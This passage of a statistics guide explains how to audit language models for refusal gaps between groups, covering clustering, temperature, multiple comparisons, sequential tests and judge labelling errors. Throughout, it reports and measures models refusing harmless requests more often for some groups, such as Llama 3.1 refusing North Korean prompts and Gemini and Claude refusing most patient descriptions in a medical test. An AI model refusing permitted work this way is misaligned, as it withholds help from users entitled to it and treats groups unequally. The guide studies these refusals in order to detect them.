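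Counting repeats as new observations can therefore make confidence intervals much too narrow. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) ran 225 scenarios about cultural values 30 times each on most of their 20 models. The answers hardly varied between runs, and the researchers calculate that treating one such model's 6,750 responses as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

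Auditors also need to count failures and attempts in the same unit. Kaur describes a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts (1.2%) had a harmful response. Dividing those four prompts by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, which is neither the per-prompt nor the per-response failure rate.

Repeating a prompt many times is useful when the auditor wants to know how often that prompt fails. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of this failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. An auditor can't use that range to decide how many different prompts the audit needs.

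Repeats can help much more in matched comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions. Randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the error than the choice of questions, because pairing had already removed most of the effect of differences in question difficulty. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference needed for significance fell from about 8 points with one answer per question to between 2 and 4 points when repeated answers were averaged.

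The same could happen in a refusal audit if most discordant pairs came from chance rather than from the group. If two thirds of the variance in the running example's pair scores were random, sending each version of a request four times would halve the total variance, so about 260 requests would be enough instead of 521. But the audit would need about 2,080 responses instead of 1,042. Repeats make sense when good requests are hard to write and responses are easy to collect. If both are easy to get, new requests are better.

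### Why temperature 0 does not solve the problem

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely next word, which should make its answers repeatable. But the measured refusal rate still depends on which prompts the auditor chose. If a model with fixed answers refuses 5% of all possible requests, the refusal rate in a random sample of 100 requests has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

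Setting the temperature to 0 can even increase the error from sampling prompts. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also hide a gap. Suppose that a fifth of harmless requests are borderline, and at the normal temperature the model refuses these 25% of the time for group A and 40% of the time for group B. If it never refuses the other requests, the overall refusal rates are the 5% and 8% of the running example. If refusal were a single choice, the model would always answer at temperature 0, because answering is the likelier option. Both refusal rates would fall to zero and the audit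 would find no gap, although users at the normal temperature would still experience one. Real refusals depend on a series of word choices, so the effect would be less clear-cut. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance, and an auditor should normally use the setting that users get.

Didenko and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and still got 80 different responses, because of how the servers grouped requests.

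Prompt wording also matters. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had GPT-5.1 rank statements about values under several paraphrases of the instructions. The correlation between rankings from different paraphrases was only 0.099 at temperature 0, compared with 0.302 at temperature 0.7.

### Errors that more prompts cannot reduce

Besides clustering, ordinary standard errors leave out error from the wording of prompts and the choice of *judge*, the model that labels each response. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared them with standard errors that also account for these two sources. The ordinary ones were 40% to 60% too small, so the fuller ones were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Kaplan cites this as a finding about typical language model evaluations.

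However, the figure is not an estimate of the effect of clustering. In Messing's safety test, three judges labelled 141 responses from four models to 36 prompts. Messing varied the judges' instructions and temperature and repeated each label eight times, producing 50,760 labels. The choice of judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall safety rate, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 17%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, as did random variation between repeats.

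Messing's analysis treats the 141 responses as separate items, although each prompt has about four responses. If responses to the same prompt tend to be safe or unsafe together, even the larger standard errors may be too small. In an audit of a gap, however, part of the judges' error cancels if the same judge labels both groups. An auditor should therefore not use the 40% to 60% figure as a general correction.

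Messing also shows why more data can make an interval less reliable. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models responded better, Messing calculated intervals from one judge with one set of instructions. With 100 comparisons, about 95% of the intervals contained the average over all judges and instructions, but with 2,000, just under 80% did. The extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording, which differed from the average. An auditor who applied a single attack wording to thousands of requests and drew a conclusion about attacks in general would have the same problem.

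Some developers report intervals that measure only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks, uses such intervals. In Messing's analysis, they do not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, while Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16. Messing recommends reading intervals based only on repeated runs as lower limits on the uncertainty.

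### Choosing a method

An auditor can account for clustering in several ways besides the clustered standard error, but all of them become less reliable when there are few clusters.

| Method | How it works | Problem with few templates |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | Draws whole templates at random, with replacement, and recalculates the gap thousands of times | The intervals are usually too narrow |
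| Cluster permutation | Swaps the two groups' labels at random for whole templates and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one | Few P values are possible |
| Adjusted chi-squared | Divides the test statistic by the design effect | The estimate of the design effect is unreliable |
| Mixed model | Estimates how much refusals, and the gap, vary between templates | The estimates of that variation are unreliable |

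In the example where three templates produced the whole gap, the methods lead to similar conclusions, and any of them summarises the evidence better than the original P value of 0.0001. The clustered standard error gives a P value of 0.09. Dividing McNemar's statistic of 15 by a design effect of 5.4 gives 2.8 and a P value of 0.10. The cluster bootstrap gives a 95% interval from about 0 to 7 points. The permutation test gives a P value of 0.14, mainly because three large templates would all favour the same group a quarter of the time by chance.

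The permutation test is a good default for testing a gap when every template serves both groups, because it requires neither an estimate of *r* nor a normal approximation. It needs at least six templates, for the same reason that the exact McNemar test needs six discordant pairs. The bootstrap is more convenient for calculating an interval. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to use both, and they warn that the Wilson interval is too narrow for rates based on several prompts from the same template.

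Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into a formula for an exact interval. Those formulas require a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is only an approximation based on variance. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters, or generalised estimating equations, a form of regression for correlated outcomes.

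Mixed models provide the most detail. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses them to estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variance comes from different sources. But the auditor has to specify the model correctly. Haq and Saldías's regression gives each prompt a separate baseline, but when each template has several variants, the model also needs a term that lets the gap between groups vary by template. Leaving out that term would treat template-by-group variation as chance differences between individual prompts and understate the standard error.

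A simpler option is to average the pair scores within each template and analyse those averages. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers, by contrast, changes the rate being measured. In the earlier example of borderline requests, where the true rates were 5% and 8%, counting a request as refused if the model refused it in at least two of three attempts would give rates of about 3.1% and 7.0%. The gap would grow from 3 points to 3.9.

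The number of templates needed depends on the method, but Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 for clustered standard errors. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give 5% false positives give 8% to 12%. Replacing 1.96 with the larger critical value from a *t* distribution, which is 2.26 for ten templates, partly corrects this. Messing found that with only three wordings, 95% intervals contained the true value 80% to 90% of the time. Simulating new data from the fitted model corrected the intervals.

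The number of templates can also overstate how much evidence there is. The example had 100 templates, twice the recommended minimum, but the gap depended on three of them. An auditor should report how many templates contributed to the gap and recalculate it without the most influential ones. If the gap disappears, the auditor should write new templates on the same subjects as the influential ones, to find out whether the model treats the groups differently on those subjects or only reacted to particular wordings.

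## Comparing many groups and testing more than once

An audit of ten languages has 45 pairs to compare, and an audit of forty identities has 780. If a model refused the same share of requests in all ten languages, about 63% of audits would still find at least one pair that differed at the 5% significance level. With forty identities, such a false alarm is almost certain. The auditor can prevent this with a stricter test for each pair, but that requires more prompts. In the running example, comparing group A with five other groups instead of one raises the requirement from 1,059 prompts per group to about 1,576.

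### One test for all the groups

The chi-squared test can compare any number of groups at once. Its null hypothesis is that they all have the same refusal rate. With *n* prompts per group, the statistic is

χ² = *n* × sum over groups of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² / [ *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) ],

where *pᵢ* is the observed rate in group *i* and *p̄* is the overall rate. The critical value rises with the number of groups, from 3.84 for two to 16.92 for ten, which keeps the false-positive rate at 5%.

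Suppose a model refuses 53 of 1,059 requests in each of nine languages and 85 of 1,059 in the tenth. The overall test gives a statistic of 17.3 and a P value of 0.04. The auditor can conclude that the ten rates are not all equal, but not which language differs or by how much. Comparing the tenth language with any one of the others gives a P value of 0.005, which is not significant after correcting for the 45 possible pairwise comparisons. The overall test can be significant when no single pair is, because it combines the evidence from all ten languages.

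If one language has a refusal rate of 8% and the rest have 5%, the overall test needs about 970 prompts per language for 80% power. With forty languages and one outlier, it needs about 1,500 per language, because chance variation in the other 39 makes the outlier harder to detect.

### Correcting the pairwise tests

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, each must reach P < 0.01 instead of P < 0.05. This keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false alarm, at 5% or less. In the sample size formula, 1.96 becomes 2.58, which raises the number of prompts needed by about half. The table shows the number of prompts needed to detect a difference between rates of 5% and 8% with 80% power.

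| Design | Comparisons | Prompts per group | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 1 | 1,059 | 2,118 |
| Group A against five others | 5 | 1,576 | 9,456 |
| Group A against nine others | 9 | 1,763 | 17,630 |
| Every pair of ten groups | 45 | 2,271 | 22,710 |
| Every pair of forty groups | 780 | 3,160 | 126,400 |

As more groups are compared, the number of prompts needed per group grows slowly, but the total grows quickly because every group needs its own prompts. Matched requests reduce the amount of writing because the auditor can reuse each request for every group. In the running example, making five comparisons raises the number of matched requests from 521 to about 776, which can be reused for all six groups.

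Choosing a reference group in advance also helps. If the auditor had planned to compare one of the first nine languages with each of the others, each of the nine comparisons would have had a threshold of 0.0056. The P value of 0.005 for the tenth language would then have been significant.

*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, where *m* is the number of tests (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026). It stops at the first P value above its threshold.

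The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports. For *m* comparisons, it finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest P value is at most 0.05 × *i*/*m*, then rejects the null hypothesis for that comparison and all those with smaller P values. Here are the three methods applied to five invented comparisons.

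| P value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni finds one gap, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. In real data, the choice matters most for borderline results. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) tested 368 demographic effects, of which 281 were significant without correction. Benjamini–Hochberg kept 276 and Holm kept 222. An auditor looking for gaps to investigate further can tolerate some false alarms and use Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm is safer for accusing a developer of treating a particular group badly.

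The auditor also has to decide which tests to correct together for multiple comparisons. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrects its tests of individual words within each comparison, but not across its nine domains or its several models and metrics, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive. An auditor should fix the set of tests in advance, because splitting it into smaller sets afterwards can make a borderline result significant.

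### The gap between the best and worst groups

Many audits summarise the results for a long list of groups as the difference between the highest and lowest rates. This difference is positive even when the model treats every group equally, because chance pushes some observed rates up and others down.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten language varieties with the same true error rate of 10%. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates was 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per variety and 4.6 with 400. With 100 cases per variety, the expected gap grew from 3.4 points for two varieties to 11.1 for twenty.

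These figures follow from the standard error. A rate of 10% measured on 100 cases has a standard error of 3 points, and the highest and lowest of ten normally distributed values are on average 3.08 standard errors apart. In the hypothetical audit, ten groups with a true refusal rate of 5% and 1,059 prompts each would show an average gap of 2.1 points between the highest and lowest observed rates. Forty groups would show a gap of 2.9 points, almost the same as the real gap the audit was designed to detect.

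A bootstrap interval, the middle 95% of the gaps in samples redrawn from the data, does not solve the problem. Since a maximum minus a minimum cannot be negative, those gaps cannot spread evenly around zero. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the interval never contained the true gap when it was zero, and contained it only 64% to 76% of the time, instead of 95%, when it was 10 points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a 2026 audit of model decisions, reports the same inflation from resampling the largest of twelve demographic contrasts.

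Sabadin and colleagues recommend that an evaluation report, separately for each kind of error:

- each group's error rate, number of cases and Wilson interval;
- the observed gap between the best and worst groups;
- the gap expected by chance, the amount by which the observed gap exceeds it, and a P value;
- the worst-served group's error rate, with its interval.

They estimate the expected gap by repeatedly shuffling the outcomes among the groups, keeping each group's size fixed. If several cases share a template, they shuffle whole templates instead.

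They applied this to systems that flag harmful messages, using test cases in eleven languages. Flagging a harmless message is similar to over-refusal, and missing a hateful one is similar to a safety failure. The table shows results for two safety moderation models, Qwen3Guard (the 8-billion-parameter version) and PolyGuard.

| Model and error | Observed gap (points) | Gap expected by chance | P value |
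|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, harmless messages flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| PolyGuard, harmless messages flagged | 12.3 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard, implicit hate missed | 68.6 | 23.5 | < 0.001 |
| PolyGuard, implicit hate missed | 39.3 | 12.7 | < 0.001 |

Gaps of 11 or 12 points in false alarms are no larger than chance would produce if all languages were treated equally. The gaps in missed hate are much larger than chance would explain. Chance adds much less to the difference when one language really is far worse than the others, so subtracting the full 23.5 points for chance from Qwen3Guard's 68.6 would understate the disparity.

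For a 10% baseline error rate, Sabadin and colleagues recommend about 200 cases per group to detect one group whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 to detect one that is 5 points higher. These numbers barely change whether there are five groups or twenty. However, these numbers are for independent cases, and the examples of implicit hate came from only about 20 templates per language. This made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent cases.

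Another option is to measure the spread of all the groups instead of the two extremes. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that chance also inflates the variance of the groups' rates, but by an amount the auditor can estimate and remove:

corrected variance = variance of the observed rates − average squared standard error.

Suppose the observed refusal rates in ten languages have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each rate has a standard error of 0.67 points. Subtracting the sampling variance gives 1² − 0.67² = 0.55, so the estimated standard deviation of the true rates is 0.74 points. If the difference is negative, the auditor reports zero.

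Bootstrap intervals need a larger correction, because each redrawn sample adds its own chance error to that of the original data. For a rate *p* based on *n* cases, the amount to subtract is about 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, roughly twice as much as before. Lum and colleagues call the result the "double-corrected" estimator. In their simulations with 100 equally treated groups, the double-corrected intervals contained the true value of zero more than 99% of the time, while intervals based on the uncorrected or singly corrected variance never did.

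For a model that predicts which Americans have high incomes, the ordinary intervals implied that the share of high earners the model identified varied by race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero variation. The variance is less useful for finding a single badly treated group. If 39 groups had a refusal rate of 5% and one had 8%, the true standard deviation would be only about 0.5 percentage points, so an auditor should still report the worst group's rate.

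### Twelve safe clips

The group with the worst rate is often one of the smallest, since small groups have the most variable rates. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) tested a classifier that screens TikTok videos for content unsuitable for children. Their test set had 790 clips, but only the 200 safe ones could be wrongly flagged.

| Language detected | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
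|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% |
| None | 12 | 2 | 16.7% |

The largest gap was 8.0 points, between English clips and those with no detected language. Fisher's exact test gave a P value of 0.59. If the classifier had flagged one fewer clip in the smallest group, that group's rate would have been 8.3%, lower than the rate for English.

Subasi and Chudziak tested every pair with Holm's correction, not just the pair with the largest gap, and found no significant differences. They estimate that the comparison of 12 clips with 46 had about 11% power. Even before the correction, 80% power would have required a true gap of 36 to 41 points. The result is therefore inconclusive, as they acknowledge.

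They also looked for differences earlier in the system, where they could use all 790 clips. A limit on text length left a median of 57% of the text from Vietnamese clips and 76% from English ones. That difference had a P value of 0.014, or 0.042 after Holm's correction for the four tests at that stage. Correcting for all ten tests, including the six on the classifier's decisions, would have raised it to about 0.13. A difference in how much of the text the classifier reads also may not change which clips it flags.

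### Intersecting groups

Combining attributes makes groups smaller. Ten thousand prompts divided equally among ten languages leave 1,000 each, enough to detect a gap of about 3 percentage points from a refusal rate of 5%. Dividing each language by two genders and four age bands leaves 125 prompts per group and raises the minimum detectable gap to about 11 points, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Groups in real data are usually less even in size. In the income data that Lum and colleagues used, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contained one person.

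An auditor also has to decide what would count as an *intersectional* effect. Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests from men in group A, 7% from women in group A and 8% from men in group B. If being a woman adds 2 points and belonging to group B adds 3, the model should refuse 10% of requests from women in group B. An *interaction* is a departure from that 10%. A rate of exactly 10% would be worse than the rate for either attribute alone, but the two separate effects would fully account for it.

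Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show how often auditors could mistake the separate effects of two attributes for an interaction between them. They created 150 datasets in which attributes had separate effects but no interactions, and tested 738 pairs of attributes in each. A common approach flags a combination if it differs from the average by more than either attribute does alone, and tests this against data with all the identity labels shuffled. This approach produced an average of 66 false findings per dataset. Shuffling removes the separate effects as well as any interactions, so the test flags additive effects as interactions.

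Their alternative predicts each combination from the separate effects and tests what those effects don't explain, while controlling the family-wise error rate. It produced 0.09 false findings per dataset and found 84% of the interactions they planted. But when they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, it raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, four times the intended rate. Existing methods, including a multilevel model designed for intersectional groups, raised at least one false alarm in at least 73% of datasets.

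Testing for an interaction takes many prompts because the estimate combines chance error from four cells. If women in group B had a refusal rate of 13% instead of the 10% predicted without an interaction, detecting that 3-point difference would take about 2,600 unrelated prompts per cell, or more than 10,000 in total. Using matched requests can reduce the number needed. Rahul and colleagues had too little data in their main sample to test for an interaction between caste and class, but they found one in 12 of 13 models when they changed the attributes of the same fictional Indian people.

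For groups that cannot be enlarged, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) bases the choice of test on the outcome counts. It uses a normal approximation if the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable outcomes, and a Bayesian method otherwise. The Bayesian method combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before seeing any data.

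This gives more suitable intervals for small groups, but it cannot make up for too little data. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of people receive an unfavourable decision, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions, before the test can show that it is worse off. By the same reasoning, if a model refuses 5% of requests overall, an auditor needs about 72 prompts for a group, none of them refused, to conclude that the model refuses that group less often.

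The default prior treats every refusal rate as equally likely, so a group with no refusals in 12 prompts gets an estimated rate of 7.1%, higher than the 5% overall rate. The procedure tests each group at the same significance level, so an auditor testing many groups still needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

*Partial pooling* uses the other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. It moves each observed rate towards the overall average, and moves the least precise rates furthest. Suppose the average refusal rate is 5% and the true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2 points. A group with 2 refusals in 12 prompts has an observed rate of 16.7% but a pooled estimate of about 6.1%. An observed rate of 8% on 1,059 prompts moves only to 7.7%.

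The pooled estimate is more accurate on average if the groups are *exchangeable*, meaning that the auditor has no advance reason to expect any particular group to differ from the others. If the model's true refusal rate for the small group is 17%, pooling will hide most of the disparity. An auditor who suspects such a disparity should collect more prompts for that group, or at least also report the unpooled rate and its interval.

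### Significant differences that are too small to matter

In a very large sample, a gap much smaller than the margin can be statistically significant. With 100,000 requests per group, refusal rates of 5.0% and 5.3% give a P value of 0.002.

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three models to diagnose a medical image that was not attached, and varied how the patient was described. For each model and type of image, there were 13 descriptions, one of them with no demographic details, and 100 responses to each, for a total of 1,300. Vohra used chi-squared tests to check whether refusal depended on the description, and six of the nine tests were significant after a Bonferroni correction. Because a sample of 1,300 makes "p alone uninformative", Vohra also reports *Cramér's V*, an effect size that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For refusals, it is √(χ²/*N*), where *N* is the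 total number of responses.

The V values separate large effects from small ones. For questions about skin moles, Claude Opus 4.7 had a V of 0.92. It diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses to a 65-year-old white man and refused almost everyone else. For chest X-rays, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a V of 0.20. It gave about ten diagnoses in 1,300 responses, with 100 responses per description. That averaged fewer than one diagnosis per description, too few for the chi-squared approximation to be reliable. A hundred responses per description is also not a large sample for comparing any two descriptions.

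Cramér's V can make a gap in a rare outcome look negligible. For refusal rates of 5% and 8%, V is only 0.06, so an auditor should report the rates as well.

Claude's result for skin moles also depended on the wording. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100 requests from the 65-year-old white man.

### Stopping as soon as a gap is significant

An auditor who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant gap makes several comparisons, even with only two groups. Each check could produce a P value below 0.05 by chance, and an auditor who stops there never collects the data that might have reversed the result. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five checks raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 16.5%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with a check after every 10 respondents, and about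 35% of them had produced a false positive by 2,500 respondents.

*Sequential tests* allow repeated checks without this inflation. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in which an imaginary gambler bets that a model is unfair. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, for matched pairs, updates it after each pair:

new money = old money × (1 + λ × score).

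The score is +1, −1 or 0, as in the sample size calculation for matched pairs. The gambler sets the stake, λ, between −1 and 1 before seeing the pair. If the refusal rates are equal, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, whatever the stake, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and declare a gap when the money reaches 20 units, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

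In the running example, the model refuses only group B in 4.5% of pairs and only group A in 1.5%. To detect a gap in either direction, an auditor could divide the money between two bets, one with a stake of +0.5 and one with −0.5, and stop when either had grown 40-fold. Half of such audits would detect the gap within about 380 pairs. By 521 pairs, about two thirds would have detected it, compared with 80% for the fixed-size test, but the remaining audits could continue testing. The average audit would use about 490 pairs.

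A stake of 0.5 is ideal for this example, but in practice the best stake is unknown. Chugg and colleagues therefore start at zero and adjust the stake as results arrive, which takes longer. They used credit, income and health insurance records to compare their method with ordinary tests repeated after each batch of data. Without a correction, the repeated tests produced far too many false positives. Halving the significance level after each batch (2.5%, then 1.25% and so on) fixed this when conditions were stable, but usually took longer than betting to detect a real gap. Chugg and colleagues did not compare betting with other sequential tests.

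The same method can monitor a model after release, including when updates change its behaviour. It can also compare several groups. For ten groups, the auditor can run nine bets, each comparing one group with the next in a list, and reject the hypothesis of equal treatment if any bet reaches 9/0.05 = 180 units.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) starts from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. At each check, the auditor calculates the probability that the full sample would give a significant result if the remaining data came from a model with no gap, and can stop early when this probability is high enough. This suits an audit with a fixed budget because it keeps most of the planned test's power.

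An auditor can also stop testing when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not it shows a gap. Pilditch (2026) does this with Bayesian intervals in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. In nine tests with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, the method used 57% to 97% fewer attempts and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. The questions must be in random order, because an easy first batch could otherwise end the test too soon.

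Under the default setting, testing stops when the interval for a score is 5 points wide, which is too wide to measure a 3-point gap, so an auditor should set a target width for the gap itself. Pilditch's method treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%, because a run with no refusals can make an interval look too narrow.

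## Errors in labelling refusals and failures

An auditor compares labels assigned by a judge, which may be a person, a list of key phrases or another language model, and these labels can be wrong. If the judge misses 10% of refusals and mistakes 2% of answers for refusals, the running example needs about 1,604 prompts per group instead of 1,059. If the judge makes more mistakes for one group than for the other, the audit can find a false gap or miss a real one, however many prompts it uses.

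### Equal errors shrink the gap

*Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of answers that it labels as answers. If the true refusal rate is *p*, then on average

observed rate = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*).

The first term counts correctly labelled refusals and the second counts answers mistaken for refusals. If Se and Sp are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's observed rate from the other's gives

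observed gap = (Se + Sp − 1) × true gap.

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, true rates of 5% and 8% are measured as 6.4% and 9.04%, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.64. The smaller gap raises the number of prompts needed by 29%, and the higher measured rates, which vary more by chance, add a further 17%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rates | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
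| 1 | 1 | 5% and 8% | 1,059 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 4.5% and 7.2% | 1,185 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 6.9% and 9.8% | 1,392 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 6.4% and 9.0% | 1,604 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 9.3% and 11.8% | 2,273 |

Mislabelling 2% of answers increases the number of prompts needed more than missing 10% of refusals does, because answers are far more common. The increase is larger for models that seldom refuse. If the true refusal rate were 0.34%, as it is for Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's website, the measured rate with these labelling errors would be 2.3%, and 87% of the responses labelled as refusals would be answers. Detecting a doubling of the true rate would take about 41,900 prompts per group, compared with 6,889 without labelling errors.

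Labelling errors are a bigger problem for matched pairs than for separate prompts. When the model answers both versions of a request and the judge mislabels one of the answers, the pair is wrongly counted as discordant. If errors on the two responses are independent, the observed discordance in the running example rises from 6% to 9.5%, and the number of pairs needed roughly doubles, from 521 to about 1,066.

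### Unequal errors create and hide gaps

If both groups have the same true refusal rate *p*, a judge that errs differently for each will still produce an average gap of

*p* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *p*) × (difference in specificity).

At a refusal rate of 5%, a one-point difference in specificity between groups creates a false gap of 0.95 points, while a one-point difference in sensitivity creates a false gap of only 0.05 points. Sensitivity matters more for harmful prompts that a model nearly always refuses.

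| | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap: group A | 5% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 5.5% |
| False gap: group B | 5% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 8.3% |
| Hidden gap: group A | 5% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 6.4% |
| Hidden gap: group B | 8% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 6.6% |

Adding prompts makes the false gap more likely to be statistically significant. It would be significant in about 12% of audits with 100 prompts per group, about 74% of those with 1,059, and almost all of those with 5,000.

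Such differences between languages are realistic. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared three language models with human annotators at telling compliance from refusal. The models' accuracy typically exceeded 85%, but was notably lower and more variable for Igbo. Even 85% is poor for this purpose, because the running example would need about 5,600 prompts per group if sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85 for both groups.

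*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal detectors in English and ten African languages. An existing multilingual detector that did not cover African languages had an F1 score below 70, while one trained on the paper's own data scored above 90. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged responses that are actually refusals. To correct a measured gap for labelling errors, an auditor needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity in each language, which F1 alone does not provide.

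Published reliability figures often don't show agreement for each language separately. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes several studies that pool agreement across languages. Raw agreement can also mislead. If 5% of responses are refusals, a judge that labels every response an answer agrees with a human 95% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which would be zero for that judge. At the same refusal rate, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 has a kappa of 0.78, which many researchers would consider good, but using it raises the number of prompts needed by half.

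### A missed apostrophe

Kashif and colleagues' study of North Korean and American prompts contains a real example of unequal errors. Each of its two datasets has 360 responses, 120 from each of three models. The first dataset asked how the model would feel about a social situation, and the second asked what someone should do, for instance about a request for housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 refused any prompts. It refused North Korean prompts 2.15 times as often as American ones in the first dataset (95% interval 1.52 to 3.31) and 1.76 times as often in the second (1.51 to 2.07).

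Their rule flagged any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that was shorter than 50 characters. An early version matched only the straight apostrophe. In the second dataset, 20 of Llama's refusals used the curved one, all in response to North Korean prompts.

| Second dataset | North Korean prompts refused | American prompts refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight apostrophe only | 38 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.15 |
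| Both apostrophes | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

The faulty rule had a sensitivity of 66% for one nationality and 100% for the other. It reduced a gap of 42 points to 8, which would not be significant in an ordinary chi-squared test (P = 0.35).

The rule also labelled some substantive answers as refusals. Of the 67 responses it flagged in the first dataset, a hand check found four that were substantive answers with a refusal phrase in the middle. All four concerned North Koreans. Two came from Llama, and removing them lowered its ratio from 2.25 to 2.15.

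Labelling refusals correctly does not help if the audit then discards them. Kashif and colleagues first ran seven tools for scoring bias, including word lists and language models, without the refusals, which excluded the responses that accounted for the gap between groups. Adding the refusals back usually shrank the measured disparity further, because most of the tools that could distinguish between responses scored a polite refusal as unbiased. With refusals included, the ratio of North Korean to American responses that the Llama judge flagged as biased fell from 2.38 to 2.03. One word list, HurtLex, showed a larger disparity, but only because it contains the word "can", which its software extracted from "I can't".

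Scoring tools score one response at a time, but a refusal gap exists only across many responses, so a better tool would not solve this. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining responses.

### Partial refusals and unintelligible answers

Some responses are neither refusals nor full answers, and how an auditor classifies them can determine the result. In the first dataset, 28 of the 160 American responses that were not refusals gave a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered, compared with 8 of 137 North Korean ones. Across the three models, the refusal rates were 24% for North Korean prompts and 11% for American ones. Counting the disclaimers as refusals would almost close the gap, with rates of 28% and 27%. Kashif and colleagues recommend a third label for responses that disclaim and then answer.

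The same choice can reverse a gap. Of the 1,743 responses that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were explicit refusals, and the rest were requests for clarification. If both kinds count, Gemma refused users who said they were Black more often than those who said they were White, by 637 to 455. It gave more explicit refusals to White users, by 15 to 7, although numbers that small could easily differ by chance.

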